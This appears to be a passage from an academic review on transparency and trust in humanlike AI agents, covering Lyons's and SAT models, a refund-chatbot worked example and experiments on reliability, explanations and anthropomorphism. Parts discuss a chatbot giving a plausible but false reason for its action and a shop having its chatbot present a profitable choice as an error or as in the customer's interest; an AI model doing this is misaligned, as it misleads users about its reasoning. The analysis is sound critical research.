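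Lyons's framework, however, has no separate element for predicted outcomes. Knowing that a robot's sensors work badly in mountains helps an operator decide how far to rely on it, but the operator still lacks a prediction of what this search will find or how long it will take. Under the SAT model, the agent should convey that prediction and its uncertainty.

Neither model includes a statement of what the agent is, but a list for humanlike agents needs one. A drone's operator knows that it is a drone, but a patient talking to "Nurse Clara" may not know that Clara is software. Lyons's element of purpose comes closest, but a statement of purpose such as "I'm here to help with your medicines" could be just as true of a human nurse.

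### A refund request, line by line

Suppose a customer has returned headphones and asks an online shop's chatbot where the £60 refund is. The chatbot runs on a language model connected to the shop's order system. The courier has delivered the parcel, but the warehouse hasn't checked it in. The chatbot can pay refunds of up to £100, and staff decide on larger ones.

The table gives a line for each element of the two models. "Doubtful" marks lines that a language model may be unable to report truthfully.

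| Element | The chatbot's line | Can the language model report this truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons: purpose | "I handle returns for this shop and apply its refund policy. I can't make exceptions." | Yes, if the shop has described the purpose fully and honestly |
| Lyons: task | "The courier delivered your headphones yesterday. I'm waiting for the warehouse to check them in." | Yes, from the order system |
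| Lyons: task (the agent's own limits) | "I sometimes get the amount wrong when an order used a discount code." | Doubtful, unless the shop has measured the errors |
| Lyons: analysis | "I compare your order date and the warehouse's inspection with the 30-day returns policy." | Doubtful, unless separate software applies the policy |
| Lyons: environment | "The warehouse is two days behind, so its records may be out of date." | Yes, if the warehouse shares this information |
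| Lyons: teamwork | "I can pay refunds of up to £100, and staff decide on larger ones. You don't need to do anything." | Yes, if software enforces the limit |
| Lyons: human state | "You seem worried about the money. Would you like to speak to a person?" | Doubtful, because it is a guess from a few typed words |
| SAT level 1: actions and plans | "I'll refund £60 to your card once the warehouse has checked in the headphones." | Doubtful, because the plan may change |
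| SAT level 2: reasoning | "I haven't paid you yet because the shop inspects returned electronics first." | Doubtful, because this may not be the actual cause |
| SAT level 3: predicted outcome | "You should have the money by Friday. About 90% of refunds like yours arrive on time." | Doubtful, unless the date and percentage come from the shop's records |
| SAT extension: two-way | "I've assumed that you want your money back, not a replacement. Tell me if that's wrong." | Doubtful as an account of what the customer wants, but the customer can correct it |

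The dependable lines repeat facts that the shop stores outside the language model. Most of the doubtful ones require the model to describe itself or the customer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. It also warns that a model can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without having a consistent picture of them.

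The level 2 line shows how hard such an error is to detect. The shop may inspect returned electronics before paying, but the chatbot may have failed to pay because the payment system returned an error. If the language model then supplied the inspection policy as a likely reason, the explanation would be false even though it described the policy accurately. The line would be dependable if the shop's software had blocked the payment and passed the reason to the chatbot.

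The level 1 line can also fail when the agent's plan changes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the value of displaying a plan depends on whether the agent still follows it after its tools return new information. If the warehouse reports a missing cable, the chatbot may switch to a partial refund. The promise of £60 would then have accurately described the plan when the customer read it, but not what the chatbot went on to do.

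The 11 lines come to about 160 words, which is a lot for a customer who mainly wants a date. Not all the SAT levels have to appear, so the chatbot could give just the planned refund and when it should arrive.

### Whether the models transfer to humanlike agents

The argument for applying these models to chatbots, voice assistants and social robots has four premises:

1. Operators rely on an agent more appropriately when they understand its purpose, activity, reasoning and likely results.
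2. Users of humanlike agents face the same kind of decision as operators.
3. Humanlike agents, or the interfaces around them, can supply this information accurately.
4. Users of humanlike agents can make good use of it, even though they work under different conditions from operators.

If all four are true, conveying the same information should help users of humanlike agents to calibrate their trust.

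Experiments give the first premise some support, though the results are mixed. The second is plausible, and more so now that language models have begun to act for people as well as answer them. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar and email. It may be allowed to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, so its user has to supervise it much as an operator supervises a drone. Lyons also looked beyond military uses, mentioning robots built for customer service, elderly care and emotional support.

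In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) use three transparency levels based on Endsley's theory for agents ranging from self-driving cars to virtual assistants. But they also say it is unclear whether findings about the signals automated vehicles give other road users apply to humanoid or household robots. That depends largely on four assumptions behind the operator research: users are trained, tasks are bounded, someone knows how reliable the agent is, and the display is separate from the agent. The third and fourth assumptions are less secure than the first two.

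Operators usually learn about a system before they use it. Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because they might rely on it differently once they understood it better. A shop's customers get no training, so they have to learn what they need from the chat itself. Li and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intentions from what it is doing, while people new to the task need to hear its reasoning and predictions. First-time users would then depend most on levels 2 and 3, where the refund chatbot's lines are hard to trust.

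But the contrast with operators is weaker than it looks. At least one of the SAT experiments used college students rather than military personnel. Operators' training will go out of date as AI systems learn and change, which is why the National Academies conclude that people will need more transparency during use. The list therefore still applies to people without training, though their lack of training is a reason to convey the information more simply.

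Designers can decide in advance what an agent should display when its task is bounded. In several of the experiments Bhaskara reviews, participants chose between two plans or among three routes, and the relevant factors were ones such as speed, coverage and fuel. Refunds are similar, with a written policy and few possible outcomes. But a customer can type anything into the same chat window, and might ask whether the headphones could interfere with a pacemaker. Nobody has prepared a display of the constraints for that question. The shop can restrict the chatbot to returns and pass other questions to staff, but restricting a general-purpose assistant in this way would remove much of what makes it useful. According to the doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, researchers don't yet understand what agents should disclose at different levels of autonomy,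 even for human-agent teams in high-stakes work.

In an experiment, the researchers know which of the agent's recommendations are right. A shop can get similar information about refunds by comparing the dates and amounts its chatbot promised with what customers received. Mirsky and colleagues recommend basing an agent's statements of confidence on this kind of task-specific record, but often no such record exists for open-ended conversation.

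Even a well-founded percentage can be ambiguous. The National Academies describe a scheme in which uncertainty can come from the data, their interpretation, the prediction or the choice of action. If the chatbot says it is 80% sure about the refund, the doubt could be about whether the parcel arrived, whether the policy covers it or whether the money will arrive by Friday. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that even a calibrated probability has little practical value if users can't tell what it refers to.

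The assumption that the display is separate from the agent causes the most problems when these models are applied to chatbots. Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface. On their map, an icon can be faint because a database shows that the vehicle lacks the right equipment, and the operator can use that as evidence about the agent's recommendation. In a typical chatbot, the same language model writes the answer, the reason for it and the stated confidence. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a model can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it has demonstrated competence.

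This makes some advice from the robot research risky for chatbots. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, suggest that a robot could convey benevolence by telling users that its recommendation is "in your best interests", and could display guilt to show that it recognises it has let someone down. They offer these as ideas for testing, and leave open how humanlike a machine teammate should be. But suppose the refund chatbot recommends store credit and says it is in the customer's best interests. The chatbot would sound just as caring if this were false, and the shop benefits when customers accept credit. If the chatbot expressed guilt about a late refund, the customer still wouldn't know when the money would arrive.

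Designers can restore some of the separation. Lyons says the information should come from "the system", which is broader than the robot. The shop could put a panel beside the chat that draws directly on the order system and shows where the parcel is, how much the chatbot can refund and how often similar refunds arrive on time. Mirsky and colleagues similarly propose combining language models with explicit records of an agent's goals, responsibilities and commitments. They caution that such records help only if the language model has interpreted people's words correctly. A panel of records also cannot show why the language model wrote a particular sentence.

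The two-way extension may suit chatbots better than the robots it was designed for. In 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues considered adding a chat box through which operators could give an agent information. They concluded that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could reliably read natural language. Current language models can do this, so a customer can type "I'd rather have a replacement" and see whether the plan changes.

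The models are also useful because people who build language-model agents have no agreed list of what an agent should convey. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) found that early adopters building multi-agent systems understood transparency in different ways, including open-source reproducibility, help with debugging and regulatory compliance. Lyons's elements and the SAT levels would give developers a common set of questions about what the user needs to know. Developers would still need a dependable source for each answer, and should not assume that the language model is one.

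## Reliability, errors and explanations: what the experiments found

Researchers have tested for decades whether people rely on a machine more appropriately when they know how often it fails, why it fails or how it reasons. Most of these experiments used machines that were not humanlike, such as detection aids and planning software for unmanned vehicles. A few recent experiments use robots that give health advice.

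### Why an aid fails and how often it fails

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

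The explanation therefore seems to have corrected under-trust, but it also raised trust and reliance when the aid wasn't reliable enough to justify them. Suppose students are told that the aid can mistake a human-shaped shadow for a soldier. Its mistakes then look understandable, whether they occur on every fiftieth slide or every third. The explanation contains no error rate, so students can't use it to tell which of these aids is worth following. A careful student might use it to decide which slides to check, but would then rely on the aid less on slides with suspicious shadows, and Dzindolet and colleagues report a general increase in reliance.

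Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid was. In a simulation, 24 people judged whether soldiers were friendly or hostile. The aid could recognise a friendly soldier with a working transponder. Otherwise it showed "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder had failed. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants what it was.

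The study measured reliance through response bias, which is how readily a person judges a target to be hostile, regardless of how well they can tell targets apart. People should be readier to judge a target hostile if the aid's "unknown" response nearly always means an enemy than if it often means a friend. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who didn't. With only 12 people in each group, the result needs support from larger studies. But the measure suits the question well, because it shows whether people rely on the aid more when it is more reliable and less when it is less so.

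*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 study of such an aid, also by Wang's team. People who didn't know the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it less than people who did. The review presents this as appropriate reliance, but the comparison alone doesn't show which group's reliance was closer to the right level.

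Correcting people's beliefs about a system may also fail to change what they do. The review cites a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped users calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Showing operators an agent's reasoning

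In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the SAT levels with people acting as operators of several different unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a top plan and a second choice. Each participant used three versions of the display. The most basic showed the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the last also showed how uncertain the agent was.

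The agent's top plan was wrong in three out of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants could succeed by taking the top plan when it was right (correct acceptance) or choosing the other plan when it was wrong (correct rejection). Both improved when the display included the agent's reasoning, so participants were judging the plans better, not just following the agent more often.

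The agent's errors also suggest that seeing its reasoning helped because operators knew things that the agent didn't. An operator who knows that the commander wants the vehicles to stay out of sight can see that the agent has considered only speed and fuel, and can reject its plan for that reason. A patient asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug usually knows less about it than the chatbot does, and may find nothing wrong with reasoning that a pharmacist would reject at once.

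According to Bhaskara, seeing the agent's reasoning improved participants' decisions in this experiment, but they reported more trust only when the display also showed uncertainty. As in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, measuring trust alone would not have revealed the improvement.

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, although further information made it worse in two studies. Transparency did not seem to affect response times or workload. The findings on people's impressions of the agent were less consistent. For example, Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but that adding information about uncertainty did not, the reverse of Mercado and colleagues' result. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues,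 2017) also reports no further increase in trust when the interface showed uncertainty.

Usability ratings conflict in a similar way. Mercado and colleagues' participants found the display more usable when it showed both reasoning and uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues found that showing uncertainty appeared to lower usability, even though operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. People may make better use of a recommendation when reminded that it could be wrong, even if they dislike the reminder. A company that chose its display by customer satisfaction might then remove information that was helping its users.

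Developers of the SAT model are more positive about trust than Bhaskara is. Chen and Barnes (2016), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, report that in tests of interfaces based on the model, participants calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. The evidence from Mercado and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that participants became better at choosing when to follow the agent. For most purposes, this appropriate reliance matters more than what people say about their trust.

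### When a robot's errors outweigh its reasoning

In most of the early experiments on transparency, the agent made no mistakes. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied both an agent's transparency and its reliability in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants looked out for targets while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a small ground robot cross a training area. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing.

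*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (US Army Research Laboratory, 2019) reports that a robot's reliability affected people's trust in it and their opinion of it, and seemed to matter more than its transparency. After seeing one error, people continued to rate the robot as less reliable even if it made no more. Their ratings recovered slowly, but they remained less confident in their own assessments than people who had seen no errors. People also found the unreliable robot less likable, intelligent and safe.

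Sharing more of the robot's reasoning increased trust in one situation, when the robot was collecting or filtering information. The laboratory suggests that detailed information might reduce some of the effects of unreliable automation on certain tasks. But if those effects include a justified loss of trust, reducing them could leave trust less well calibrated.

The experiment is weaker evidence against transparency than the laboratory's headline suggests. Even in the less transparent condition, the robot explained its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. In the more transparent condition, it also explained the logic underlying its decisions. The experiment therefore compared a fairly transparent robot with a very transparent one, and cannot show what would have happened if the robot had explained nothing.

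Neither transparency nor reliability affected how well participants detected targets, how heavy their workload felt or how well they understood the situation. The target-detection result is weak evidence about reliance, because participants looked for targets while monitoring the robot and, unlike the operators in Mercado and colleagues' study, had no recommendation from it to accept or reject. Understanding the robot better could therefore do little to improve their decisions.

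A lasting drop in trust after an error may be justified. Someone who has watched a robot fail at one of ten events has good reason to rate it below a robot that handled all ten. The lower rating becomes a mistake if it persists after a long run of successes or after engineers have fixed the fault. To tell whether people under-trust the robot, one would need to compare their estimates with its actual error rate.

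### Robots that give health advice

Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in HRI*, studied a robot performing triage, the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care. In the scenario, a robot that may make errors assesses someone arriving at a hospital with suspected Covid-19. The researchers varied how transparent the interaction was and examined participants' trust and the decisions they made about their health.

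Robot errors affected trust, as earlier research had found, but the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. High transparency also led participants to make better-informed decisions about their health. The second finding is more useful for judging calibration, because participants with the same trust score can make better- or worse-informed decisions.

Transparency could produce this benefit by giving people a detail they can check. Suppose a triage robot misreads a patient's temperature and advises going home. If it gives only the advice, the patient has little reason to question it. If it also tells the patient that it measured 36.8°C, a patient whose thermometer at home read 39°C an hour ago can ask for a second reading. A general explanation, such as that the robot "uses advanced sensors to assess symptoms", wouldn't expose the error because it leaves out the measurement.

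Nesset and colleagues say their findings could lead to greater adoption of robots in areas such as health. But better-informed patients might also rightly refuse a robot's advice more often, so adoption and good decisions don't necessarily increase together.

*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied what happens when a robot contradicts a person's memory. In an online experiment, 176 people watched videos of Furhat, a robot with a face and a voice, acting as a family healthcare assistant. It told a fictional user to take medication at a different time than the user remembered. Four versions of the video combined high or low transparency with high or low sociability.

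When the robot was less transparent, people most often explained the disagreement by assuming that the user had misremembered. When it was more transparent, they were more likely to consider outside causes, such as someone else in the household having changed the robot's information. Recognising that possibility could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a pill.

This change did not appear in the trust questionnaire. Ratings of the robot's reliability, competence and ethics did not differ significantly between the four versions. Neither did ratings on the questionnaire's transparency scale (p = 0.748), even though the researchers had varied the robot's transparency. Participants apparently drew different conclusions from the same disagreement without feeling that the robot was more or less open with them.

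People who sided with the user's memory reported somewhat less trust in the robot than those who followed its suggestion, but this difference was not significant either. The participants were also advising someone else after watching a video, with no risk to themselves. Lee and See define trust as requiring some vulnerability, so these ratings may be weak evidence of how a patient would respond at home.

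### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

A navigation robot can cause harm because it failed to detect a hazard, or because it detected one and accepted the risk to save time. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared how people respond when an agent gives each of these explanations.

Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, carried out two scouting missions in a virtual environment resembling a first-person shooter game. A partner led the way and warned them about explosives. Half the students followed a four-legged robot and half followed a human soldier. An experimenter secretly controlled the robot. Students with the human partner met the person controlling the soldier before they began.

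In each mission the partner first led the student safely around an explosive. After its next instruction, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. In one mission the partner then admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

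The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The table gives the average ratings for the human and robot partners combined.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
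| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner explained its error, the students' ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and ability ratings partly recovered. After it explained its choice, ability ratings improved, integrity ratings hardly changed, and benevolence ratings fell further. From this explanation, the students had learned that their partner was willing to put them at risk for the mission.

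Kox and colleagues had expected the partner's admission that its sensor was weak to make its perceived ability harder to restore. They suggest that "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology, or that students saw the partner as competent and blamed its sensor. Some students described the partner and its sensor separately in their written answers. That distinction may be fair when judging a soldier's character, but it is no reason to rely on the partner again, because the sensor is still too weak.

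The partner gave an explanation in every mission, so some of the recovery in ability may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. Time alone can't easily account for the difference in benevolence, though, because benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

The choice explanation may have calibrated trust better than the error explanation did, although the word "repair" suggests that only the error explanation succeeded. The choice explanation gave students accurate information about the partner's priorities, and they lowered their opinion of its benevolence accordingly. Kox and colleagues similarly say that they want calibrated trust, not maximum trust, and that losing trust can be a sensible response to unexpected behaviour.

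The results also give companies a reason to describe deliberate choices as errors. Suppose the shop has set up the refund chatbot to recommend store credit, and a customer complains. "Sorry, I got that wrong" is likely to restore more goodwill than "The shop prefers to give credit." But only the second reply gives the real reason for the recommendation, which would help the customer judge the chatbot's next one.

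*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) examined a similar distinction in a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise to the human player. The robot presented the breach either as a mistake or as intentional, and then either apologised or denied responsibility. People were more likely to retaliate when the robot presented the breach as intentional and then denied responsibility. Because retaliation is behaviour, this result doesn't depend only on questionnaire answers.

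An explanation can also prevent trust from falling. In an earlier experiment by Kox and colleagues (2024), 82 people worked with a robot that departed from the planned route on a virtual military mission. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but stayed stable when it gave one. The researchers also varied whether the detour turned out better or worse than the original plan, and the outcome affected trust similarly with or without an explanation. The explanation therefore protected trust in the robot after poor detours as well as good ones. This resembles Dzindolet and colleagues' finding, though a bad outcome does not always mean the decision was bad.

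Kox and colleagues' 2025 experiment found no difference between trust in the human partner and trust in the robot. Both were characters on a screen, and the students rated even the human as only moderately humanlike (2.7 out of 5, against 2.2 for the robot). With 22 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. However, a master's thesis from Delft, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, found that participants trusted the robot less at first, but that trust fell more sharply and recovered less fully after a human teammate's mistake than after a robot's. The thesis also found that people could regain their good opinion of a teammate without becoming equally willing to rely on it again.

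That last finding is a problem for most research on trust repair. Kox and colleagues asked students whether they would take the partner on another mission, but did not let them choose whether to follow it after the explosion, so the results show what the students thought of the partner and only indirectly what they would have done. Connor Esterwood, who studies trust repair in robots, thinks it is still unclear whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises restore trust.

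### What the reviews found and what counted as success

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to help, though its effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how the information was displayed. The evidence was most promising where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. In these settings, transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness without adding to mental workload.

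Their conclusion helps reconcile two of the experiments above. Mercado and colleagues' participants had to choose between plans, and seeing the agent's reasoning helped them choose. Wright and colleagues' participants mostly watched the robot, and more detail about its reasoning did not improve their performance. Asking a chatbot for advice is closer to choosing between plans, which is encouraging for interaction transparency. But Mercado and colleagues' participants also had relevant information of their own, and a chatbot's user may have none.

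Errors consistently reduced trust in the experiments, and there is reasonable evidence that information about an agent can improve decisions when people can act on it. The results are mixed on whether transparency raises trust. It did in Mercado and colleagues' experiment once the display showed uncertainty, but in Wright and colleagues' experiment it did so only for some of the robot's tasks. *Who Should I Believe?* found no detectable increase. There is no reason to expect a consistent effect, since accurate information should raise trust in a good agent and lower it in a bad one.

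Researchers nevertheless often treat higher trust as a good result. Eight of the experiments described above varied what people knew about an agent's reliability, reasoning or mistakes and also measured trust. In three of them, Mercado and colleagues, Wright and colleagues, and Kox and colleagues (2024) present a rise in trust, or the prevention of a fall, as a benefit. The 2025 experiment by Kox and colleagues is a borderline case, because they describe recovered trust as repair but say that calibration is the goal. The other four experiments (Dzindolet and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Nesset and colleagues, and *Who Should I Believe?*) either compared trust or reliance with what the machine deserved, or looked separately at how people interpreted its advice or acted on it.

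This group is too small and selective to show how common the practice is in the field, but the reviews suggest the same pattern. Bhaskara describes improving trust in the system as one of the aims of transparency. Mehrotra and colleagues, whose systematic search covers 2012 to June 2022, observe that interest in calibrating trust grew more slowly than interest in promoting it. They also found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust, so two experiments reported to have improved it may have measured different things.

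## How humanlike features shape what people expect of an agent

In most of the experiments on reliability and reasoning, researchers gave people information, such as an error rate or the reason for a plan. People also form expectations from an agent's humanlike features, which designers may have chosen for other purposes. A name, a friendly tone or a pair of eyes can make an agent pleasant to use, but can also lead people to expect the abilities that go with those features in a person.

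### When people see an agent as humanlike

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-part theory of when people anthropomorphise. People know far more about humans than about any unfamiliar machine, so they reason from what they know about humans until they learn more about the machine. They also want to understand and predict the things they deal with (effectance motivation), and treating a machine as if it had intentions gives them at least a guess about what it will do. Finally, they want company (sociality motivation), which something humanlike may seem to offer.

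The theory implies that transparency can reduce anthropomorphism. Suppose an owner asks a voice assistant to turn off the hall light and the whole house goes dark. The owner may decide that the assistant is being stubborn. If an app shows that the software registered the request as "all lights", the owner has a better explanation and no longer needs to attribute the mistake to stubbornness.

Anthropomorphism in this sense isn't necessarily a mistake. In a 2008 passage that Haresamudram quotes, Epley and colleagues separate whether such an inference is accurate from when people make it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the attribution from the cues that encourage it, such as first-person pronouns, emojis, names and voices. A company controls these cues,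 but not what people conclude from them.

Mind perception is narrower than anthropomorphism. It means judging that something can think, feel or intend, and a person can find a robot's hand humanlike without making that judgment. Haresamudram treats mind perception as one part of anthropomorphism, though some researchers nearly equate the two.

Psychologists study mind perception by asking which mental capacities people attribute to something. In a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, 2,040 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 capacities. Their answers mostly reflected two dimensions, experience (including hunger, pain and joy) and agency (including planning, memory and self-control).

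Haresamudram asked about the same capacities in chatbots, voice assistants and robots, along with an adult, an infant and a dog. This time the capacities grouped differently, with planning, communication and memory forming one group that the thesis calls task-oriented cognition. On these capacities, the agents' ratings did not differ significantly from the adult's, and the infant and the dog scored lower. On emotion, morality and other reflective capacities, the agents scored well below the adult. Ratings differed little between the chatbot, the voice assistant and the robot. But the agents that participants encountered had all planned a trip successfully, and none was designed to show emotion, so a companion chatbot might receive different ratings.

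### Cues that are easy to notice but say little about ability

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a person perceives. Its trustworthiness assessment model, which describes how people get from the first to the second, builds on psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. For example, people can't see extraversion directly, so they infer it from someone's talkativeness and colourful clothes.

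In the model, the accuracy of such a judgement depends on four things. A cue has to be relevant to the system's actual trustworthiness and available to the user, who then has to detect it and use it sensibly. A chatbot's error rate on tax questions would be highly relevant, but users rarely have access to it. A link to a source may be relevant and available, but it won't help a user who overlooks it.

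Users can notice a warm tone in every reply, but any company can give the same tone to a good model or a bad one. This is increasingly true of voices too. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a travel assistant seemed about as humanlike with a synthetic voice from ordinary consumer software as with a recording of a real man. When a humanlike voice is this easy to obtain, users can learn little from it about the agent's quality.

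A cue can be relevant to one judgement and irrelevant to another. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The university had taken an existing service, added its logo and colours to the interface, and made only small technical adjustments. Among the 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT, trust in the university's chatbot was higher. They also considered it more private and noticed fewer hallucinations.

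The logo is reasonable evidence of purpose, in Lee and See's sense, because a university has less reason than a company to profit from its users. It is also some evidence of privacy, since the university's service did not use chats to train models. But it is weak evidence of how often the answers are wrong. The university's chatbot displayed its warning about false information only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT had one beneath the text box, so people may have been less alert to errors in the university's version. Because this was a survey, it can't show which of these differences affected trust, or whether people used the two chatbots for different kinds of work.

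Schlicker and colleagues add that one person's assessment can become a cue for someone else. If a coworker recommends a chatbot because they liked its manner, the recommendation sounds like independent evidence of its quality, and the person who receives it can't tell that it was based on the chatbot's tone.

Even a cue that helps people choose between agents may not help them decide which of an agent's answers to trust. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a pleasant voice would sound the same on routine and unusual questions, so it would not show the user which answers to check.

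### The ready-made mental model

People who talk to a chatbot for the first time already have a mental model of how it will behave, because they know how people behave in conversation. Much of this model is accurate, since they can rephrase a question, refer back to "the second one" or ask for a shorter answer, and the chatbot will usually respond as a person would. In contrast, people seeing an industrial robot's control panel for the first time usually know that they don't understand it.

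If a user's mental model of an agent is wrong about something that affects reliance, transparency has to correct a belief as well as supply missing information. This is harder, because people who think they already know how an agent behaves have little reason to look for information about it. Lyons's model and the SAT model list what an agent should convey to someone who lacks information, but they give less guidance on correcting mistaken beliefs.

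This argument holds only if people start by applying their model of a person to the agent, the model misleads them in ways that matter, and using the agent doesn't correct it quickly enough.

There is good evidence that people apply some social habits to machines. Haresamudram and colleagues describe a line of research called "computers are social actors", which found that people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and preferred computers that flattered them. Later studies have not always reproduced such results, and some researchers think these responses fade as people come to understand a technology.

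However, people don't seem to assume that a machine resembles a person in every way. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate language models on 40 mental capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75, and physiological ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12. These ratings resemble those in Haresamudram's study. People seem to start with the idea of something closer to a capable adult without feelings than to a whole person.

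The second claim is plausible because people keep the parts of their model of humans that matter most for reliance. A lawyer who cites a case has normally read it, but a chatbot can invent a citation. A nurse who notes an allergy today will normally have a record of it next week, but whether a chatbot keeps the note depends on its memory settings. Applying the human model could also make people trust an agent too little, if a silly mistake on an easy question led them to dismiss its sound answers to hard ones. But the evidence here is mostly examples. The experiments in this section had people rate agents or use their answers, and did not test whether humanlike features made people worse at predicting an agent's mistakes.

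A follow-up study by Chen and colleagues bears on whether using a chatbot corrects people's mental model of it. Some of the 604 participants answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta before rating the mental capacities of language models. Using Theta made no clear difference across all participants. But among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as companions, those who used Theta rated the models' cognitive capacities lower than those who didn't (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among people who had watched a video presenting the models as tools.

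Experience can correct some beliefs, but Theta gave people unusually good reasons to revise theirs, because half its answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Someone who asks a real chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may never find out that the answer was wrong. The case for correcting the human model is therefore strongest for new users and for questions where mistakes stay hidden, and weaker for tasks such as switching off lights, where the result is obvious at once.

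### Whether humanlike features raise trust

On average, humanlike features increase people's trust in an agent. Haresamudram and colleagues summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues that covered 78 studies of robots with about 6,000 participants. It found that humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses, including their trust. Another meta-analysis, covering about 11,000 people and several kinds of service agent, also found a positive effect on trust. For text chatbots, Ferrario and colleagues report that a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein found a small positive effect on a mix of outcomes that included trust, attitudes and behaviour. These averages don't show whether the agents deserved the extra trust.

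In Haresamudram's *Talking body*, 785 people each watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto planning a holiday. Otto was either a plain loudspeaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices, some robotic and some lifelike. Body and voice each affected how humanlike Otto seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. Participants rated Otto about as highly on the qualities that matter for trusting a person (competence, benevolence and integrity) as on those that matter for trusting a technology (functionality, helpfulness and reliability).

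In another of Haresamudram's experiments, people used a chatbot themselves to book a trip to Aarhus in Denmark. They found a friendly version with emojis and personal pronouns more humanlike and likeable than a robotic version, but did not trust it significantly more. Letting people type freely instead of pressing buttons did not significantly change trust either, though it made them more willing to depend on the chatbot in future.

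Trust did differ in one comparison, where people who watched a video of a chatbot, with or without a voice, trusted it more than others trusted a speaker doing the same task. They also found the chatbot more humanlike, which Haresamudram had not expected. Haresamudram suggests that a recording of a chat unfolding on a screen may have been livelier than footage of a speaker.

Haresamudram concludes that performance matters more for trust than humanlike traits do, but the experiments don't establish this, because every agent completed its task. *Talking body* deliberately had every agent succeed, so that differences in performance wouldn't affect trust. The results show that humanlike features made little difference to trust when the agent succeeded, but not how much a failure would have reduced trust or whether a friendly manner would have limited the loss.

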